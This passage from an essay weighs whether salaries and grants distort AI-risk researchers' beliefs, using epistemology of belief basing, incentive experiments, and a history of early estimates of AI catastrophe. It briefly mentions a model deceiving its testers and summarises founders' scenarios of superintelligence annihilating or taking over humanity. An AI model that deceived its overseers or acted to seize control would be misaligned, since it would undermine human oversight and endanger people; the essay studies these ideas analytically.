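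Lehrer thought the reasoning still gives the lawyer knowledge. If he was right, and if knowledge requires a belief to rest on good reasons, then the lawyer's belief rests on reasoning that does nothing to cause it.

Many philosophers disagree. Goldman found the example unconvincing because the lawyer decides what to believe by consulting the cards. Robert Audi pointed out that if the cards had gone the other way, the lawyer would have believed an innocent man guilty, and that he would have trusted the cards even if his client had been guilty. Korcz answers that both complaints depend on the cards being unreliable. If they were reliable and the lawyer knew it, it would seem natural to say that the proof gave him a further reason for his belief. Bondy and Carter take a middle position, arguing that the lawyer does infer his client's innocence from the evidence and that this is enough for his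 belief to rest on it. But they allow that he may not know his client is innocent, because he could easily have been wrong.

Carl is like the lawyer, except that his salary sustains his belief instead of the cards. He is also more believable, because it is hard to imagine someone following a proof, accepting every premise, and still doubting the conclusion. The argument for AI catastrophe isn't a proof. Plenty of people think it is a good argument but aren't persuaded by it, and Carl would be one of them if nobody paid him.

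McCain discusses a related case from Jonathan Kvanvig, in which Jim is running for Congress for irrational reasons. Jim gives the public good reasons, and eventually realises both that they are good and that they aren't what moves him. He decides to keep running anyway, because they are good. Kvanvig thinks that Jim's campaign has become rational. McCain replies that Jim has acquired something he needs to run for good reasons, but isn't yet doing so. That seems the better description of Carl too, since he could come to believe because of the argument but doesn't yet.

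### Theories that make room for the lawyer

Marshall Swain agreed with Lehrer but wanted to keep the link between basing and causation. His theory counts a reason as a basis if it causes the belief, or if it is what he calls a pseudo-overdeterminant. A reason is a pseudo-overdeterminant if it would have caused the belief had the actual causes been absent and the person still had both the belief and the reason. Without the cards, the lawyer could still believe in his client's innocence only if his desire to think the client guilty were gone too, since that desire would have prevented the belief. Without the desire, the reasoning would have convinced him, so it counts as a basis for his belief.

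Joseph Tolliver objects with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates from it how long the pendulum takes to swing. Her belief about the swing rests on her belief about the length, and not the other way round. But if she had both beliefs without the measurement, her belief about the swing would support her belief about the length, so Swain's theory seems to make each rest on the other. Korcz adds the case of a lawyer who rejects the reasoning for her belief because of how the cards fell. Without the cards, she would not doubt the reasoning and it would convince her, so by Swain's test her belief rests on reasoning she thinks is wrong.

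Swain's test has another disadvantage in a dispute about incentives. It stipulates that Carl goes on believing without his pay, so it can't settle the critic's question of whether he would.

Doxastic theories don't require a reason to cause the belief that rests on it. On the simplest version, a belief rests on a reason if the person believes it is a good reason for the belief. Tolliver's version adds, roughly, that learning the reason would have made the conclusion seem more likely, which handles the pendulum case. These theories give Lehrer the answer he wanted, but their conditions for basing are too easy to meet. In the encyclopedia's example, a cult member named Ezekiel accepts on his leader's word that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Nobody would conclude from this that his belief about the price of bread rests on his belief in God.

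People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Korcz describes Wiley, who has filled his head with pictures of roadrunners and then sees a blur cross a desert road. He correctly concludes that it was a roadrunner, because in that desert a small blur probably is one. But when asked how he knows, he sincerely says he saw the bird clearly. A researcher could be just as sincere, and mistaken in the same way, about why they fear AI.

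Korcz's own theory, published in 2000, accepts either kind of connection. A reason can be the basis of a belief if it causes or sustains the belief through a chain that stays within the person's beliefs, experiences and inferences, as long as the person hasn't rejected it. It can also be the basis if the person judges it to be a good reason, provided that this judgment comes from the belief and the reason and not from, say, a cult leader. Critics may say that this merely joins two theories to escape the counterexamples to each. The reply is that people do take account of evidence in two ways, by simply responding to it and by reflecting on it.

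The basis of a belief can change while the belief stays the same. In one of Korcz's examples, someone reasons that every great poet is a revolutionary, that Pablo Neruda was a revolutionary, and that he must have been a great poet. Later they see that this doesn't follow, but by then they believe that every Nobel laureate in literature is a great poet, and Neruda won the prize. Likewise, a researcher could still hold a belief they argued for in a 2006 essay, but now on the basis of a different argument.

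Ye's theory requires both a cause and a judgment. A belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief, and does so because the person believes that the reason supports it. Ye compares this to moving a cursor on a screen. Pressing a key on the mouse triggers the movement, but only because engineers built the computer in a certain way. Similarly, Mei's judgment that the argument supports her conclusion enables the argument to affect her. According to the encyclopedia, a reason can presumably play this causal role by sustaining an existing belief, so a person can acquire a belief first and a basis for it later.

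Ye also distinguishes basing a belief on evidence from basing it properly. Suppose a detective concludes from fingerprints and witnesses that John is the murderer, but thinks this evidence implicates John only because of a tea-leaf reading. His belief is based on good evidence, but it would be properly based only if his judgment about what the evidence supports were also justified. A standard worry is that this demands too much of young children, who form sensible beliefs without thinking about evidential support. Ye answers that the judgment need not be explicit or use any technical concept.

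### Where the theories disagree

The table gives the answer that each theory implies for the four researchers when we ask whether their belief rests on the argument.

| Theory | Ruth | Henrik | Mei | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustaining cause (Moser) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Original cause only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Interventionist (McCain) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pseudo-overdetermination (Swain) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
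| Doxastic (Tolliver) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Causal or doxastic (Korcz) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if he judged the argument for himself |
| Causation caused by believing (Ye) | Yes | Possibly | Yes | No |

By Swain's definition, Henrik's belief still rests on his past reason, because the definition allows for reasons that a person no longer has. Ye's definition doesn't say when the reason must cause the belief, so it doesn't settle Henrik's case.

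The answers for Carl depend on the argument doing nothing to sustain his belief. Suppose instead that his attachment to the job has faded a little, so that he now needs both the job and the argument to go on believing. The argument is then a contributing cause. On Ye's theory, his belief now rests on the argument, and Moser's theory can allow the same. On McCain's theory, it still doesn't, because the argument isn't enough to sustain the belief without the job. I suspect this is common in any profession. A defender who says that such a person believes because of the argument and a critic who says that the person would stop believing without the pay could both be right.

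The theories also differ over whether the job itself is a basis for the belief. Under McCain's general definition, a belief can rest on anything that directly and actually causes it, including a wish. Ye thinks people can't base a belief on a wish if they think the wish has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. On that view, Carl's belief isn't based on money, even though money keeps it going. The critic can accept this without giving up the maintenance claim, which is about what keeps the belief going.

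McCain's theory is the most useful for this dispute because its test involves removing the incentive and seeing what remains. Theories on which Carl's belief rests on the argument may still be right about some sense of "his reasons", but showing that the argument is his reason in that sense doesn't answer the critic.

Henrik is a difficult case for people who defend the field by pointing to early writings. He has an essay from 2006 as good as Ruth's and Mei has nothing of the kind, yet it is Mei whose belief now rests on an argument. If Henrik's pay stopped, he might well keep believing out of habit. But if his pay has kept him from rereading his essay, and rereading it would change his mind, then the pay is maintaining his belief without being a basis for it on any of these theories.

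### When incentives choose the reasons

All of these theories start from the reasons a person has, but incentives often act earlier, by influencing which reasons the person comes to have. Kunda (1990) argued that motivation affects reasoning through biased strategies for "accessing, constructing, and evaluating beliefs". A study described in ScienceDaily's *People's motivations bias how they gather information* (2019) suggests that people also stop gathering evidence sooner when it favours the conclusion they want.

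When a reader stops reading can strongly affect what they conclude. Suppose that half of the papers on some question are alarming and half are reassuring. A fair reader who picks five at random and sides with the majority ends up alarmed 50% of the time. Another reader also allows for five papers, but stops as soon as the alarming ones are ahead. This happens after one paper with probability 1/2, after three with probability 1/8, and after five with probability 1/16. This reader ends up alarmed 11/16 of the time, or about 69%, without misreading any paper. Anyone who looked at the margins could correct for this, because the alarming papers are never ahead by more than one, but someone who checks only which side is ahead will not notice.

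The opposite habit is to keep looking when the evidence is unwelcome. *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, an essay on the rationalist site LessWrong, gives the example of the statistician R. A. Fisher, who insisted that nobody had established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer. Tobacco firms paid Fisher as a consultant, which may have given him a motive to decide that the evidence was still insufficient. A call for more research is hard to criticise because it sounds responsible. A safety researcher who responds to each reassuring result by asking for another experiment could be doing the same thing.

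These incentives need not be financial. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, points out that answers that our peers like are also rewarding, and that evidence against a belief we value is unpleasant to approach.

The reader who stops early has a belief that rests entirely on the papers they read, and it passes McCain's test. Whether the maintenance claim is true of this reader depends on which evidence has to stay the same. If it is the evidence the reader already has, removing the incentive would not change the belief. If it is all the available evidence, removing the incentive might lead the reader to read the papers they skipped and change their mind.

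### Degrees of confidence

The definitions above treat belief as something a person either has or lacks, which suits the maintenance claim but not the inflation claim. McCain mentions that one could give mental states finer values according to their strength, which suggests a way to extend the definitions to catastrophe estimates. The extension sketched below is not McCain's own proposal.

Let c(R, I) be the estimate a person gives with reasons R and incentive I, and let c(R, 0) be the estimate the same person would give with the same reasons and no incentive. The size of the inflation is then

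inflation factor = odds of c(R, I) ÷ odds of c(R, 0).

A factor of 1 means the incentive makes no difference. The inflation claim is true if the factor is above 1 and c(R, 0) is at least 10%, the threshold set earlier for counting someone as a believer. The maintenance claim is true if c(R, 0) is below 10% but c(R, I) is at least 10%.

Suppose Ruth, like the researcher in the earlier example, stated 30% instead of 20%, an inflation factor of about 1.7. According to every theory in the table, her belief rests on the argument, and she would keep it without the pay, but her number is still too high. Showing that a belief is well based in the ordinary sense therefore doesn't refute the claim that it is inflated.

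We can split Ruth's estimate into a share from the argument and a share from the job only if the two act independently. If the job makes her give the argument more weight, removing the argument would also remove the job's effect, and the shares would add up to more than the whole.

The factor also keeps Ruth's reasons fixed, so it misses any effect the job has had on what she has read. Suppose that without the job she would have read more widely and would now put the risk at 15%. Her odds are about 2.4 times what they would have been, which is a factor of 1.4 from what she read multiplied by a factor of 1.7 from how she weighed it. If we took away her pay and left her with the same papers, we would see only the second factor.

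## Whether incentives distort judgment before or after the evidence is weighed

An incentive could change how people weigh the evidence, or it could change only what they are willing to say. Experimenters can tell these apart by varying whether people learn what they stand to gain before or after they weigh the evidence. People who are willing to lie for money can do so whenever the offer arrives, but people who need to feel honest have to convince themselves that the evidence supports the conclusion that pays, which is easier if they already know which conclusion that is.

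### The advice game

In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen asked participants to recommend one of two investments to a less informed client, and paid them a $1 commission if they recommended a particular one. The Before group learned of the commission before looking at the investments, while the After group learned of it after looking at both but before giving their advice. A Control group was offered no commission.

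By the time the Before and After groups gave their advice, they had the same information and could earn the same one-dollar payment. The researchers also varied how easy the paid option was to defend.

| How the paid option compared with the other | Recommended it, Before | Recommended it, After |
|---|---|---|
| Each was better in one way, risk or return | over 60% | 33% |
| Never better, and sometimes worse | 53% | 25% |
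| Plainly worse | about 30% | about 30% |

In the After group, the share recommending the paid option stayed near 30% in all three rows. Some of these advisers were probably just taking the dollar, since about as many recommended the paid option when it was plainly worse. In the Before group, the share was about twice as high in the first two rows, but fell to the same 30% in the third, where no reasonable person could have thought the paid option a good one. Learning about the money early seems to have raised the share only when advisers could find some argument for the paid option. Even a weak argument seems to have been enough, because timing had just as large an effect when the paid option was never better.

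Another possible explanation for the gap is that advisers in the After group had probably formed an opinion before they heard about the commission and were reluctant to change it. If so, an early judgment protects people partly because they like to be consistent, which would also make them slow to change their minds for good reasons.

### A larger test, with beliefs

*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) reports a much larger set of online experiments by two of the same researchers, with 9,323 advisers. In the game, each product is an urn of five balls, and the client receives the value of a ball drawn from the chosen urn. Product A has three balls worth $2 and two worth nothing, so it pays $1.20 on average. Product B is equally likely to be of high quality, with four $2 balls, or low quality, with two. The adviser sees one ball drawn from B and earns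 15 cents for recommending whichever product carries the commission.

Before the draw, B is also worth $1.20 on average. A worthless ball is three times as likely to come from a low-quality urn as from a high-quality one (3/5 against 1/5), so after seeing one, an adviser should think it 75% likely that B is low quality. B is then worth 0.25 × $1.60 + 0.75 × $0.80 = $1.00 on average, and recommending it costs the client 20 cents. If the commission is on B, an adviser who forgets or ignores the ball can recommend B with a clear conscience, because the two products look equally good again. An adviser who gives the ball half its proper weight, as the researcher in the earlier example did with reassuring evidence, will think that recommending B costs the client about 11 cents.

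The experiment that assigned the order at random had 299 advisers, 213 of whom drew a ball that conflicted with their commission. Among these 213, 79% of those who saw the commission first recommended the product that earned it, compared with 62% of those who saw the ball first. The order made no significant difference when the ball and the commission favored the same product (89% compared with 86%). The 17-percentage-point gap among conflicted advisers is smaller than the gaps in the 2020 study but in the same direction.

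Showing advisers the ball and the commission on the same screen didn't help. They behaved much like those who had seen the commission first, so the protection seems to come from having time to take in the evidence before learning which product pays them. The protection was partial, since most advisers who saw the ball first still recommended the product that paid them.

Recommendations alone can't show what advisers believed, so Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also asked them how likely it was that B was low quality, and paid them for an answer in the right range. When the ball conflicted with an adviser's commission, the answer tended to be closer to the original 50%, as if the adviser hadn't seen the ball. This suggests that the incentive led people to neglect unwelcome evidence more than to take it as support for the opposite conclusion. But advisers who chose to see the commission first, and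 did, were also less attentive to welcome evidence, and there was only weak support for the idea that they were especially inattentive to unwelcome evidence. Some of the effect of timing may therefore be ordinary distraction, with advisers thinking about the money instead of the ball.

In another experiment, advisers could ask to see either the commission or the ball first. Of those recruited from the general online pool, 55% asked for the commission first, as did 45% of a sample who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. 41% still asked to see the commission first when doing so cost a third of its value, and 30% asked to see the ball first when that cost the same amount.

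Advisers' recommendations depended on both their character and the order in which they saw the commission and the evidence. The experiment could separate the two because a random draw sometimes gave advisers the order they hadn't asked for. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, those who saw the commission first recommended the paid product 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who saw the evidence first. Among advisers who got the opposite order, this gap disappeared, because the selfish advisers behaved better when they had to look at the evidence first and the conscientious ones behaved worse when they couldn't.

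Nobody has yet reported whether practice removes the effect of order. Lai, Wang and Yang (2026) registered a replication in April 2026 under the original's title, *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, but the registration gives no results. They plan to have at least 300 people play 40 rounds in a laboratory at National Taiwan University, and to tell them after each round how good product B really was. They also plan to change the original game, which always put the commission on the product that was actually worse. Advisers didn't know this and played only once, so it can't explain the effect of order, but it made conflicts of interest more common than they would be by chance.

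### Bargainers who learned their side late

An older experiment used evidence that looks more like the material AI researchers argue about. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Both participants knew that they had identical papers and that a judge had already read them and decided on an award. The award was $30,560.

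Each participant guessed the judge's award and said what settlement would be fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and if they didn't, the judge's figure applied. According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the participants, delay cost both sides legal fees, and anyone whose guess came within $5,000 of the judge's award earned an extra dollar. So they had a reason to agree quickly and a small reason to guess accurately.

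Half the pairs learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before they read the case papers. The other half learned their sides just before negotiating, after they had read the papers and made their guesses. In the first group, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second. The researchers had expected this because they thought it was easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once they controlled for the difference in how the two sides saw the case. This is what one would expect if biased reading caused the failures.

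These results are less secure than their fame suggests. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their side from the start again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis put most of the probability on there being no effect. They still call their replication successful, because the effect went in the same direction and biased weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the difference in settlements. The mechanism seems to have some support, but the evidence doesn't justify expecting a gap as large as 28% against 6%.

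The same case also shows how the bias might be reduced. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 98 business students negotiate it, all of whom knew their side before they read the papers. In the control group, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than defendants did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. The others had to write down the weaknesses of their own case after reading. Their gap was $4,676, which was no longer systematic, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. Students who had read the evidence with an interest in the outcome could still correct their judgment when they had to look at the evidence from the other side.

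Simply warning people about the bias didn't work. In earlier research, participants who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Supporters of Mechanize and of MIRI did much the same in their exchange on the EA Forum, where each camp saw the other's incentives more readily than its own. Knowing about motivated reasoning may not protect a safety researcher from it unless that knowledge leads to a habit such as listing the best reasons to expect no catastrophe.

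Professionals also seem to make self-serving judgments of fairness. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that found this bias in Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards and linked it to strikes. Stark and Milyavsky, in a study of 468 American law students, cite earlier research that found the same bias in lawyers representing one side. The field evidence is harder to interpret than the experiments because a union may exaggerate for tactical reasons without believing what it says.

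### When the incentive is gone

Some people gave up money and kept the belief, which the first section cited as evidence against the maintenance claim. An experiment by two economists makes this evidence harder to interpret.

In *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, Chen and Gesche (2016) had advisers recommend one of three risky options to a client. Option A was so risky that only someone who enjoys risk should want it. More than half of the advisers recommended it when they earned a bonus for doing so, but almost none of the control group, who had no bonus, did. The advisers then chose an option for themselves, with no bonus for anyone. Slightly under 10% of the control group chose option A, compared with almost three times as many of those who had earlier been offered the bonus. When they advised a second client, again without a bonus, 30% of the advisers who had been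 offered the earlier bonus recommended option A, and almost none of the control group did. Chen and Gesche's working paper, *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, puts the difference at up to six times.

Roughly half of the effect on advice therefore remained after the incentive was removed. The advisers' choices for themselves are especially informative, because someone who had merely lied to a client would have had no reason to take the bad option when their own money was at stake. Chen and Gesche explain this by people's wish to think well of themselves. An adviser who changes the recommendation as soon as the bonus stops is admitting that the bonus caused the first one, and it is more comfortable to decide that option A was good all along.

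We stipulated earlier that Carl, the invented researcher whose belief depends on his salary, would drop the belief if he resigned, but a real person in his position might not. He has given talks about the danger for years, and changing his mind on the day his pay stopped would suggest to him and everyone else that he had never been sincere. If he kept the belief, the maintenance claim as defined would be false of him, even though the money would still be responsible for his estimate. So we learn most from a departure from the field when the person also reconsiders the evidence afterwards.

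This applies to optimists too. An engineer who spent years at an AI company telling friends that the risk was negligible would have the same reason to keep saying so after leaving. The experiment lasted only one session, so it can't show whether the effect would fade over months. But it suggests that asking whether someone still gets paid is a poor way to find out whether pay has influenced them.

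### Belief without payment

People can also hold on to a belief after losing the evidence for it even when nobody has ever paid them to believe it. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. The classic demonstration is *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard. They asked participants to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, then told them they had done well or badly, regardless of how they had actually done. The experimenters later explained this, but participants who had been told they did well still rated their ability more highly than those told they did badly.

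Wishful thinking can't fully explain this, because participants with low scores also kept a belief they would presumably have been glad to lose. More likely, people who hear a surprising result think of reasons for it. A participant with a low score might remember being bad at reading people's moods, and would still have that memory after learning that the score was fake.

Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross tested this idea in 1980 with a belief that had nothing to do with the participants. People read two case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. Even after learning that the cases were fictitious, they tended to believe what the cases had suggested. The results indicated that the belief persisted partly because people had come up with an explanation for it. Either relation is easy to explain, since firefighters need both courage and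 caution.

Perseverance also has remedies. In the 1975 study, participants' false beliefs about themselves generally disappeared if the experimenters also explained how perseverance works. In later studies by Anderson, which Babcock and colleagues cite, perseverance weakened when people had to work out how the opposite belief could be true. The first remedy is surprising because a warning did not help bargainers. The explanation may have worked where the warning failed because the 1975 participants had no stake in the answer and were hearing about a specific mistake they had just made.

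Belief perseverance matters here because a critic could be right that a researcher's belief has outlasted its evidence but wrong to blame the money. If Henrik's forgotten argument from 2006 turned out to depend on a false assumption about how people would build AI, he might still believe its conclusion with or without a salary. Researchers who write explanations of how a catastrophe could happen may be especially prone to this, as may critics who write explanations of why it couldn't.

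### From the laboratory to AI risk

People who weighed the arguments for catastrophic risk before anyone paid them resemble the After group. If defenders are right about these people's early writings, a question for the next section, then grants and salaries can't have affected how they first read those arguments.

But this protection covers only the evidence they had at the time. Ruth had no money at stake when she read the argument in 2006. She read every later result on language models while drawing a salary from a safety nonprofit. In judging those results, she is in the same position as Mei, who joined because she needed a job, and the advisers who knew about the commission before they saw the ball. So is anyone whose income depends on AI being safe enough to sell.

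A simple calculation shows how far biased weighing of new evidence could move a fair early estimate. Suppose Ruth's 20% was fair, and she then sees two results, one three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming and the other three times as likely if it isn't. Weighed fairly, they cancel out. If she gives the alarming result its full weight and the reassuring one only half, her odds rise by a factor of 3/√3, or about 1.7, and her estimate goes from 20% to 30%. A second pair of results weighed the same way would take it to 43%. Her estimate would have more than doubled, although the evidence as a whole should have left it unchanged. Starting with a fair estimate wouldn't prevent this mistake, though the experiments don't show that real researchers make it repeatedly.

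The mistake also requires ambiguous evidence, as the advice game showed, and much of the evidence used in forecasts about AI is ambiguous. A transcript may make clear whether a model deceived its testers in a particular experiment, but it takes judgment to decide what this implies about a much more capable system built several years later by different methods. We should expect incentives to influence that judgment more than the reading of the transcript, and catastrophe estimates depend heavily on judgments of this kind.

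These experiments may not show how large the effects would be in a career, which is worth vastly more than the 15 cents or a dollar the advisers earned for a few minutes' work. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia multiplied the payments by 10 and by 100 and found no significant change in the effect of information order. But even the larger commission was only $15, and just 110 advisers took part at that level. The effect of a salary is unclear, because it gives people more to lose by changing their minds but also gives them time and a professional duty to think carefully.

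The advisers also had to choose between their own gain and that of a stranger they would never meet again. A safety researcher who overstates the danger usually has no client to cheat, and may sincerely think that erring towards caution protects people. This removes some of the guilt that made self-deception useful in the game, but it also makes an exaggerated estimate easier to live with.

Peer criticism is probably the most important thing missing from these experiments. Nobody questioned an adviser's reading of the ball, and the bargainers guessed the judge's award before their opponents had said anything. Researchers publish their arguments, and rivals have good reason to look for flaws. Their criticism could help researchers as listing weaknesses helped the business students, if the critics don't share the researchers' incentives and the researchers take them seriously. A researcher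 who hears objections mainly from colleagues with similar jobs benefits less.

A reputation for accuracy could help too, but only if people can find out who was right. Babcock and colleagues doubted that even experienced litigants would learn much from going to court, because a person who keeps losing can blame the judges. Litigants at least get a verdict. A researcher can build a record on questions settled within a year or two, such as whether a new model will pass a certain test, and might become more careful as a result. But this feedback can't correct the researcher's estimates of catastrophe.

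## What the founders believed before the large grants

Defenders of the field are mostly right that its founders reached their views before anyone offered large sums for work on AI risk. But the founders rarely put a probability on catastrophe in their early texts, and three of the people who did most to spread the worry had also wanted superintelligence to arrive early.

### Founders who wanted superintelligence

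Histories of AI risk usually start with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

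That proviso is the only hint of danger in the famous passage. Good gave a probability for the machine's arrival, not for the danger, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. He also wrote that human survival depended on building it early. The paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Nobody funded research on AI risk until long afterward. When the paper appeared, he held research posts at an Oxford college and a computer laboratory, where enthusiasm about computers would have helped him more than alarm.

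Good became more pessimistic with age. By 1998 he was retired and in his eighties, and nobody was paying him to hold his views on AI. James Barrat reports in the book *Our Final Invention* that Good wrote in private notes that year that "survival" should perhaps be "extinction", because competition between countries would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind more dramatically. In 1996, as a teenager, he published an essay urging people to create minds smarter than their own as soon as they could. He reasoned that a superintelligence would discover and follow moral truths if they exist, and that if they don't, nothing of value would be lost even if it killed everyone.

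Yudkowsky (2008) describes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* how he gave this up. By 2001 he was admitting more and more risk, but kept "finding new justifications for just the same plan". Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a device that forces a chosen outcome without thinking. Working on the story led him to see intelligence as a process that steers the future towards a target, whatever the target is. He concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity, roughly by turning everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

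A second post, Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), dates this realisation to late 2002. Yudkowsky writes that among people who hoped to build a general AI, anyone who admitted to not being ready to write code saw their status drop "like a depleted uranium balloon". If he is right, he had a reason to stay optimistic.

Yudkowsky wrote both posts about six years later, for readers who admired people for admitting mistakes, so the story of a painful conversion made him look good. He also admits that he can't bear to reread his old writing and isn't sure what happened in which year. One reader who remembered the period thought most of it had happened about a year earlier. But the early essays still exist, so we don't have to rely on his memory to know he reversed his view. Neither post gives a probability of catastrophe.

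Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, both wanted and feared superintelligence. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he warned that people might mistakenly give a superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humanity. For instance, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem might turn the whole solar system into a calculating device. He also recommended getting superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology in the wrong hands, and because people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually.

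### The first numbers

The oldest figures come from the early 1970s, when Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 British and American computer scientists, none of whom is now called a founder. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes his brief report. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the rest substantial, and a few overwhelming. AI safety grants did not yet exist, so they can't explain those answers.

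In his 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. That figure covers disasters from every cause, not just AI. It has no end date and includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential. In his rough ranking of ways intelligent life could suddenly go extinct, badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after misused nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. A reader could therefore accept the 25% and still put the risk from AI at a few percent.

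At a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100 (*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, 2008). The median guess was 19% for human extinction from all causes and 5% for extinction caused by superintelligent AI, which tied with nanotechnology weapons as the highest for any single cause listed. The median for AI killing at least a billion people was also 5%, which suggests that many participants thought an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. The survey was informal, and the report doesn't give the number of respondents. The medians exclude blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so they could be too high. People who attend a conference on global catastrophic risks are also more likely than most to expect a catastrophe.

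Three years later Alexander Kruel, a member of LessWrong, began emailing AI researchers to ask what they thought. Shane Legg, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was among the first to reply. Kruel asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Legg thought that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would play a part. But for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

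Several academics gave Kruel far lower figures when he asked them for the probability of extinction from AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe. Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist, said less than 1% and called his answers wild guesses. The computer scientist Tim Finin said 0.1%, and Pat Hayes said zero and called the idea "ludicrous". Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, said 0.01% for the current century, even though he gave even odds that machines could do about 80% of human jobs by 2050 and a 90% chance that they would become vastly superhuman within five years of reaching human level.

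Kruel chose whom to ask, and his sample includes only those willing to answer in public. Others refused, including one who regarded speculation about AI as a waste of time. He also changed the wording of his questions as he went along. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the latest version, in which he asks about extinction within 100 years and assumes that somebody has created the dangerous kind of AI. The academics had incentives too. One LessWrong reader suspected that AI researchers would naturally tell outsiders not to worry and then ask for more funding.

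Müller and Bostrom ran the largest early survey, in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, and they gave the worst outcome 18% on average.

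The average depends heavily on who replied. Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24%, and 65% of those invited replied. Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI put it at 18%, and 49% replied. Bostrom or Müller had helped to organise these events. Of 100 highly cited AI researchers, the 29 who replied put the chance at 8%. Members of a Greek professional association put it at 6%, but only about 10% replied. Counting all four groups equally would give an average of 14%. The 8% matters most to the dispute about money, because in 2013 very few senior AI researchers had anything to gain from predicting a catastrophe.

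| Source | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | At least 25% | Existential disaster from any cause, no end date |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Median 5% | Extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100 |
| Legg, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within about a year of human-level AI, if people build it badly |
| Nilsson, 2011 | 0.01% | Extinction this century from badly done AI |
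| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Mean 18% | Existential catastrophe in the long run, if machines match humans in most professions |

These figures don't form a trend, because no two of them measure the same thing.

### When the money came

The founders' work already had some funding before the large grants. Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Donations funded the institute and paid its staff, including Yudkowsky. Bostrom had run the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005. Legg had won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Singularity Institute, but by 2011 he stood to gain far more from building AI than from warning about it.

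Much larger sums arrived in 2015. In January Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and in July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) contributed to that round and made AI risk one of its priorities the following year. Holden Karnofsky, who led it for years, had needed persuading. In 2012 he publicly declined to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors.

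The origin claim therefore looks weak for the founders, at least as far as money is concerned. Bostrom wrote the first version of his paper in 2001, four years before he had an institute. Yudkowsky had a paid position when he changed his mind, but his donors had backed a project to build a superintelligence, so he had a financial reason not to become afraid of it.

Other incentives are harder to rule out. Yudkowsky stopped wanting to hasten superintelligence, but he still believed that it would decide humanity's future and that a few people who understood this could make the difference. Someone who enjoyed being one of those few would have lost little by the change. He recognized this temptation in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where he writes that it would have been too prideful to say he had almost destroyed the world, because this would have confirmed "my own importance in the scheme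 of things".

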